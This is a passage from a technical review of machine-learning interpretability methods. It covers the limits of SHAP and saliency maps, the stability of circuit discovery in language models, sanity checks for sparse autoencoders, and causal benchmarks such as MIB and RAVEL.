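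Günther and colleagues conclude that users can deduce no "tangible information" from current explanations of single predictions unless the developer assures them that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This is too strong, because SHAP scores satisfy completeness, so a user can always work out the model's average output from them, even if knowing it does not reduce the complexity of the remaining candidate models.

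They also count SHAP as uninformative in an example where two features are always equal, because its scores depend on inputs that never occur. But only those inputs distinguish $2x_1$ from $x_1 + x_2$, so the scores can reveal which features the model relies on.

They also show that a gradient is informative for any differentiable function with limited slopes if it comes with a stability guarantee, namely that within a radius $r$, the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. Like low curvature, this guarantee limits the user's error in predicting the effects of changes from the gradient, at least within that radius. Ordinary stability tests compare explanations at a limited number of nearby inputs, so passing one does not provide this guarantee.

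Even a guarantee about how fast the score can change may not help with a complete method. Near $x = 1$, the score is $x$ for $f_{\text{up}}$ and $2 - x$ for $f_{\text{down}}$. Both scores equal 1 at $x = 1$ and change by 1 per unit of distance, so a user who knows the score and the limit on its rate of change still can't tell which function the model computes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are duplicates, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make the same predictions on the data, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for $2x_1$ and $x_2$ first for $2x_2$. A single ranking for both models has to be wrong about one of them or leave the features tied. The result matters to someone who wants one answer for all equally accurate models, but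 a loan applicant only needs an answer about the model that the lender used.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report with an attribution. If the reported assumptions include the baseline, a user can at least see what the input was compared with to produce a score.

### Looking for a signal nobody suspects

Querying the model works only if the user knows which feature to change. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the user does not know. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

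They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check what a network had learned, they added the signal to images it had not assigned to that class and counted how many it then assigned to it. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

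They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity, using three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map for an image containing the signal with a map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the signal. If they are alike, nothing in the map would alert a user.
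- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for an image with the signal. If they are alike, a user might wrongly suspect the normal network.

The results for hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
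| Cause for concern | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods could reveal the tag to someone who knew to look for it, but none revealed the blur. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag and the most prone to false alarms. The normal networks' maps also highlighted the tag (their similarity to the map of the tag alone was 0.46 to 0.61), so a bright tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it.

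The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, yet by their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike. The difference may have little to do with the signal, since networks trained separately on similar photographs can also have very different gradient maps. Comparing two normal networks would show how much difference to expect, but a user usually has only one network and can't make this comparison.

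TCAV, which tests concepts that the user names, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate that the network relied on a planted signal.

The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When people had no warning about spurious signals, the median rating for a network that relied on them was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but only TCAV combined with a warning brought the median below the midpoint of the scale.

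### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people miss. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. Given Integrated Gradients maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate with images that contained no signal and came from unaffected classes, even though the maps for these images show nothing obvious to a person.

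However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples of networks with that signal. Someone who does not know the signal can't produce such examples. The experiment shows that the signal leaves traces in the maps, but not that a user could discover the signal from those traces.

A saliency map for a single image can't show some of the signals a model relies on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows on photographs with a planted red patch. The network misclassified a sheep as a cow in a photograph without the patch. Grad-CAM could not highlight the missing patch, but tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image revealed it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attributions can also miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations.

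Examining many explanations together may help. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations for a class and have people check them. In recordings chosen to contain spurious correlations, this method revealed that a model was using laughter to predict applause. Nobody has to specify laughter in advance, but a person still has to recognise that it is the wrong evidence.

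### After every invariance test

The scores for $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$ would pass the tests described so far. Integrated Gradients gives equivalent networks the same score, and the score stays the same if we shift the input and the baseline together. A small change in $x$ changes the score only slightly, and randomising the weights generally changes it. The swapped map from earlier passed such tests while crediting the wrong feature. Here the scores are right, but the user can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because no invariance test checks whether a score uses the comparison the user cares about.

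An attribution that passes the tests also can't show that a network relies on a signal missing from the input. A map for an X-ray without a tag may be stable, depend on the network's weights and correctly describe that prediction, even though the network would change its diagnosis if a tag were added. A user who suspects the tag can check without an attribution, by adding it to untagged X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change.

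## Do explanations of internal components survive resampling and random baselines?

Attributions describe how a network's output depends on its inputs, but not how the network computes that output. To explain the computation, researchers try to identify the parts of the network that carry out a task. Nobody knows in advance what the right parts look like, so researchers can't check these explanations by eye. Instead, they test them by repeating the search on new examples and by running it on networks with random weights.

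### How to find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. In a language model, the components are mainly attention heads, which pass information between words, and MLPs, which process each word separately. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Its 32,491 connections, called edges, link these components to each other and to the model's input and output.

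Scoring an edge takes a pair of inputs. "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table" calls for a plural one. Researchers run the model on the first input $x$, but replace the value that passes along edge $e$ with its value for the second input $x'$. If $M_e(x)$ is the edge's value for $x$, and $Y$ measures the model's preference for singular verbs, the edge's score is

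$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

If the preference falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score is −0.3. Researchers average the scores over many pairs and keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values.

Measuring every edge this way is slow, so most methods estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

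### Repeating the search on new examples

A circuit found this way is an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the estimate varies. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two sets share by the number in either set:

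$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 10 edges with 6 in common have 14 edges between them, so their index is $6/14 = 0.43$.

The researchers used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. The tasks were verb agreement, working out which of two people receives an object, and completing a span of years with a later year. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 datasets at random, with replacement, from the original examples. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Circuit error is the share of examples on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model:

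| Source of new data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The rows cover different tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts. For the five model-task combinations that all three rows share, the published figures give average indices of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

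For the base Llama model on the task with two people, the circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But sampling noise makes two new datasets differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size, so something else probably differed between the experiments.

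Much of the instability comes from edge scores that vary across examples. In GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically varied by about half its average, even when the researchers measured it exactly. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Choosing a fixed number of edges then amplifies small differences, because two edges with nearly equal averages can swap places at the cut-off.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the task with years, the most typical circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama had 28 edges, and the circuit found with another setting had 10. They shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086 ($3/35$). The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges. The two circuits still had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

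These overlaps are low but far above chance. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would share an edge only about 1% of the time. The researchers also collected 330 circuits for the task with years in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. Four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits according to their list of frequencies, but seven according to the accompanying text.

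Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index under the bootstrap is above 0.8. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task meets this standard. But the index doesn't show how well a circuit matches the full model's behavior. GPT-2 small on the task with two people and the base Llama on verb agreement had nearly equal indices, 0.67 and 0.66, yet the GPT-2 circuits disagreed with the full model on 11% of examples and the Llama circuits on 80%.

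Some circuits stay stable when the examples change. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle the difference between living and lifeless things. In four models, circuits found from three sets of examples had indices of 0.8 to 1.0, and circuits made of random edges could not do the task.

Edges can also vary with little effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Two circuits used to reduce sycophancy, each found from a different sample of examples, had an index of only 0.58, but their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few edges hardly changes it.

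Different search settings can give different circuits that are both correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a chain in which corrupting any component breaks the output. A search that corrupts components finds the whole chain, but one that starts from a corrupted run and restores one component at a time finds only the last component. To account for this, *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search with many settings and sorts edges by how often they recur, though the result still depends on which settings the analyst includes.

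### A steadier score and a problem with templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method moves from one input to the other in $K$ equal steps and gives every step the same weight, although the edge's value may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient $g^k$ by the change in the edge's value $a$ during that step:

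$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose the output is $y_1^2 + 0.8y_2$, where two edges carry $y_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 = x$, and the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The first edge contributes 1 to the output and the second 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP gives these scores. EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks the edges in the wrong order.

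Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like this. The theorem doesn't cover sampling noise, so experiments are needed to tell whether CEAP is also more stable. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. Across four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

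The researchers ran this comparison separately for each prompt template because they had found that different templates activate different circuits. When they computed a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. The researchers also found different circuits for different templates in the other tasks and in a second model.

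A model may use different components for different phrasings, so this kind of variation need not be an error. Similarly, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ depends on different features on either side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. Averaging over templates can hide the difference. If half the prompts use one circuit and half use another, every large sample contains about the same mixture, and the search returns the same combined circuit each time, even though it doesn't describe how the model handles any single prompt.

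Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they altered a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the altered circuit encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuit overlap between templates rose, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount.

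### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. Their method works with any algorithm that turns a set of examples into a circuit. For image networks, the components are channels, each of which holds the output of one filter, and the examples are 50 pictures of one class, such as crocodiles. The method has four steps:

1. Delete each picture with probability $p = 0.6$, and run the algorithm on the rest.
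2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. For each channel, count the share of runs in which the circuit includes it.
4. Keep the channel if a statistical test shows that its true share is above $\tau = 0.95$, reject it if the share is below 0.05, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from the deletions. Changing one picture can affect only the runs that keep that picture, which are 40% of them. A share of 0.95 can therefore fall to 0.55 at worst, so most runs still include the channel. With $r$ changes, the share of runs affected is at most $1 - p^r$, and the majority survives as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$. Solving for the largest whole number gives

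$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With these settings, $r = 1$. An edit can add, remove or replace a picture.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after up to $r$ edits, but they prove only that the majority vote on each certified channel does. A channel whose vote share fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would miss the threshold on the edited set, so the method would abstain on it.

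They also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes, keeping the pictures the same and changing only the random deletions. The mean overlap between a class's circuits was 0.973. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error in a share of 0.95 is about 0.007, so only channels very close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit. The overlap shows that 1,000 runs are enough to count the votes accurately. It isn't comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found, because they resampled the examples.

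### Is a circuit relevant because it is stable?

Anani and colleagues call their procedure "stable by construction". An algorithm that returned the same channels for every class would also be stable, just as a constant saliency map would be, so stability alone does not show that a procedure identifies the channels a model relies on.

A guarantee that is too strong can prevent a circuit from being relevant to its class. One experiment required circuits found from 50 pictures to survive up to 59 edits to that set. The guarantee therefore covered replacing all 50 crocodiles with buses, so no channel could be certified both as part of the crocodile circuit and as absent from the bus circuit. This setting deletes 99% of the pictures, which leaves about 60% of the runs with none, and the circuits' accuracy fell noticeably. With 1,000 pictures per class, the same guarantee allows only a small part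 of the set to change, and accuracy recovered.

Evidence of relevance has to come from somewhere else. The researchers set every channel outside a circuit to zero and measured how often the remaining network recognised pictures of the circuit's class. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, and ImageNet-C contains blurred pictures:

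| Pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than the ordinary circuits but worse than the certified ones, so the high threshold improves on averaging alone.

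These accuracies are hard to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score 1.00 on crocodile pictures. Running the crocodile circuit on other animals would show how often it wrongly predicts "crocodile". A circuit that explains a network should also reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right at least 87% of the time when the full network was wrong. The circuits may detect their own classes well, but they don't explain why the network misclassifies those images.

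The large gains also depended on how the algorithm scored channels. With two other scoring rules, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two percentage points, and certification made a difference of at most about two points in a vision transformer.

The result for GPT-2 small on the task with two people is easier to interpret, because the full model answered every prompt correctly. The stable edges were enough to do the task, since the certified circuit also answered every prompt correctly with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for the best ordinary circuit.

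### What a sparse autoencoder produces

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Its encoder computes the strengths $z_j$, nearly all of which are zero for any one word. The decoder stores the directions and a constant $b$. Each pair of a strength and a direction is a unit, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. A language model usually generates a unit's description, such as "words about deadlines", from passages that activate the unit. Another model then uses the description to predict where the unit is active, and the unit's interpretability score measures how successful these predictions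 are.

The units a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the units recurred.

Here, at least, the stable units are also the relevant ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the units that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. They measured this separately from stability, so the two results did not have to match. The unstable units had little effect individually, but groups of them spanned the same subspace of the activations across seeds. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane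 as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two autoencoders can learn the same plane without sharing any direction.

### Autoencoders for random transformers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* asked whether a map changes when the network's weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ask a similar question about autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each:

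- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

They scored 100 units from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same at every layer tested, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits earlier work on one-layer transformers, in which scores also differed between trained and random models.

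The autoencoder units for random models mostly responded to one word or a few, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained models, later units responded to a wider range of words. A random network still represents the same word consistently, so a unit that detects the word "span" is easy to describe, and the description is correct. The edge-like slopes of an untrained image network are correct in the same way. But the interpretability score failed the test, because it can't distinguish a word detector from something the model learned.

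*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, gives a partial answer by comparing autoencoders for the trained Pythia-1B model with autoencoders for a randomly initialized version. Those for the trained model did better on most tests, especially sparse probing, which checks whether a few units can predict a concept such as a review's sentiment, but their interpretability scores were only slightly higher. Some of the probing gap comes from the models themselves, because a classifier given all the activations is right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

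The random model won on one test, targeted probe perturbation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that this test is too unreliable to use. Chanin also rejected spurious correlation removal, one of the tests the trained model had clearly won.

### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model as trained and randomises part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder's weights. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more. The researchers trained them all on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 units per autoencoder and 2,304 numbers per activation.

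In the main comparison, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on interpretability and the best baselines scored 0.87. Their respective scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing, which tests whether changing some units can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it says Parisians speak.

The closest match usually comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, such as a real feature of the model, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

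The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. They explained 58% and 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary autoencoder and 79% for the soft-frozen one. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units had interpretability scores above 0.7. The exception was sparse probing, where the frozen decoder matched the ordinary autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. But the version with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines when each unit is active, so this result doesn't show that a wholly random autoencoder would do as well.

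Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders. Their other experiment supports this more directly because the true features are known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. The directions were independent, which should have made them easier to recover than real features, which are often correlated. The reconstruction score did not distinguish the four autoencoders, which all explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

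## How do causal benchmarks compare explanations of internal components?

Resampling and random baselines can expose a bad explanation of a network's internal parts. To show that a part does what an explanation claims, researchers intervene on its activations, and the result depends on the values they substitute.

### Three ways to overwrite an activation

Suppose a small network adds two-digit numbers and records the carry in an activation $a$, which is 5 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 3 otherwise. If $x_{10}$ and $y_{10}$ are the tens digits and $r$ is the last digit of the answer, the later layers compute

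$$10\Big(x_{10} + y_{10} + \frac{a-3}{2}\Big) + r$$

For 17 + 25, $a$ is 5 and the output is 42. Overwriting $a$ gives:

| What replaces $a$ | New value | Output for 17 + 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 17 |
| Its average over random sums | 3.9 | 36.5 |
| Its value from another random sum | 5 or 3 | 42 or 32 |
| Its value from 30 + 47 | 3 | 32 |

The network never produces $a = 0$, so setting $a$ to zero gives 17, which is wrong with or without a carry. Resample ablation avoids such values by copying $a$ from another random input. About 55% of random sums have no carry, so the answer changes about 55% of the time, which shows that $a$ affects the answer but not what $a$ represents.

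An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on a contrasting input. If $a$ holds the carry in a sum whose answer is 42, then copying in the value of $a$ from 30 + 47, which has no carry, must change the answer to 32, not to 77, the answer to 30 + 47.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses resampling as an invariance test. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be resampled without changing the network's behaviour, so the method resamples them and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If $a$ records only the carry, we can copy its value from 36 + 48, which also carries, and the output should still be 42. Vague hypotheses pass more easily because they allow fewer substitutions. If the hypothesis is only that $a$ depends somehow on all four digits, we can copy $a$ only from the same sum, which changes nothing.

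### Scoring circuits of every size

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables, such as the carry in addition. The circuit tasks are to work out which of two people receives an object, do two-digit arithmetic, answer multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answer school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

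To test a circuit $C$, the researchers give every edge outside it the value from a contrasting input. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the contrasting input's answer. The circuit's faithfulness compares $m$ for the circuit with $m$ for the full network $N$ and for an empty circuit:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

They compute $f$ for circuits $C_k$ containing different proportions $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% upwards, and summarise the results with two measures:

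$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

If $m$ is 4 for the full network, −4 for the empty circuit and 8 for some circuit, then $f = 12/8 = 1.5$. A circuit can score higher than the full network if it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. CPR is higher for such a circuit, while CMD counts the excess as an error of 0.5, so CMD better measures whether a circuit explains the network.

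The version of EAP-IG that moves step by step between the two inputs did best on average on both measures. Measuring every edge's effect exactly did not always help. On the task with two people, exact measurement had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. For Qwen, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.02 and random circuits had 0.72. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They also point out that edges can have a different effect together than when measured one at a time, as with Alice's gender and credit.

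Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. One entry averaged the scores of several methods and achieved the best CPR on all three combinations of model and task that it covered. Another entry dropped edges whose scores changed sign when its designers resampled the data. Arad and colleagues call its CMD results especially strong, but in their figures, removing these unstable edges did not reliably produce circuits closer to the network. On nine combinations, the entry beat the best EAP variant twice, by 0.01 each time, tied twice and lost five times, once by 0.45 to 0.09.

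In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared its method, RelP, with the benchmark's original methods on Llama 3.1. It reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. RelP takes gradients through a simplified replacement for the network.

### Networks with known circuits

A circuit can reproduce a network's output without being the circuit the network uses. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to implement circuits they had chosen. Most of the circuits come from short programs for tasks on sequences of symbols.

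Training requires the output to change as it would in the program when researchers copy a circuit component's activation from another input. It also requires the output to stay the same when they do this to a component outside the circuit. Networks trained without the second requirement gave the right answers, but components outside the intended circuit still affected their outputs.

Gupta and colleagues knew the correct edges, so they scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing). On 16 networks, ACDC, which finds edges by intervening on them, scored highest, but EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. A method that learns which edges to keep was a close third. A version of that method that selects whole components did clearly worse, and plain EAP did poorly.

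The training may have disadvantaged some of these methods. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, which could explain the poor results of plain EAP. Each network also performs only one task, unlike a language model.

Mueller and colleagues included one network of this kind, and the methods ranked differently on it. The version of EAP-IG that did best overall scored 0.71, behind plain EAP with average values at 0.78. Exact measurement scored 0.28, worse than guessing. One network is not much evidence, but this result is a reason not to assume that the method with the best faithfulness score has found the right edges.

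### Finding a variable inside an activation

The other half of the benchmark concerns single variables. A transformer may spread the carry over many of the numbers in an activation. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a few directions that hold the variable. If $\pi$ projects onto those directions, the intervention copies only that part of the source's activation into the base:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \pi h_{\text{source}} + (I - \pi) h_{\text{base}}$$

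If the carry lies along the first axis, for example, replacing the first coordinate of a base of (5, 1) with that of a source of (3, 8) gives (3, 1). Training adjusts the directions to make the network's answers match those of a hypothesised algorithm. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the answers match.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) contains the newest results, published in November. Its method, PSI, resembles DAS but takes its training targets from the network's own answers. The figures below are percentages for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. The last row is an entry to the 2025 competition that added a non-linear step to DAS.

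| Where the method looks | Position of the correct option | Carry | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33 | 26 | – |
| The whole activation | 46 | 35 | 53 |
| Autoencoder units | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Single neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| DAS | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| PSI | 80 | 52 | – |
| Non-linear DAS | 81 | – | 83 |

Autoencoder units did no better than single neurons. DAS has an advantage because its training uses the hypothesised algorithm to construct directions, whereas the methods for units and neurons only select from existing ones. PSI's small lead on the first task comes from more data and longer training. When Muratore and Mathis made these equal, the two methods performed about equally well on that task, and PSI did worse than DAS on attributes of cities.

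A low score can mean that a method missed the variable or that the network doesn't have it. Mueller and colleagues mention both possibilities for the carry variable in addition, which no method located well. People carry when they add, but the network may add in another way.

The benchmark also discards examples that the model gets wrong, which hides a difference that Muratore and Mathis measured on science questions. They copied activations from questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. The recipient gave Gemma's answer to the source question in 85.9% of pairs with directions trained on Gemma's own answers, and in 72.1% with directions trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark's own score, however, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.5% compared with 70.0%. Scoring against the right answer can therefore favour the less faithful explanation.

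### Changing a city's continent but not its language

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether intervening on a feature changes one attribute of an entity without changing its others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a supposed "continent" feature, they give Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" after the same intervention on "People in Paris speak".

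The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as it should, and the Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average, here in per cent for cities and other entities, or prompts, that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
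| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, also trained on Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained on Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Iso is an invariance requirement and, like the others, it is easy to meet on its own. An intervention that does nothing leaves every attribute unchanged, so it scores 100% on Iso for prompts that the model answers correctly. Its average of Cause and Iso is then at least 50%, even if its Cause score is 0%. That is higher than the averages for principal components and the autoencoder, and not far below the average for DAS, so Cause and Iso need to be read separately.

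No method could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods trained with labels did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself stores these attributes together. Huang and colleagues accept that perfect separation may be impossible and treat such failures as information about the model.

The requirement can also be wrong for a particular model. A country determines its continent, so a model might infer that Paris is in Europe from the fact that it is in France. In that model, a faithful intervention that changes the country to Japan would also change the continent to Asia, and RAVEL would count this as a failure.

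### Do SHAP scores predict what autoencoder units do?

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed applied input attributions to the 32,768 units of an autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the units' activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed attributions for both classifiers.

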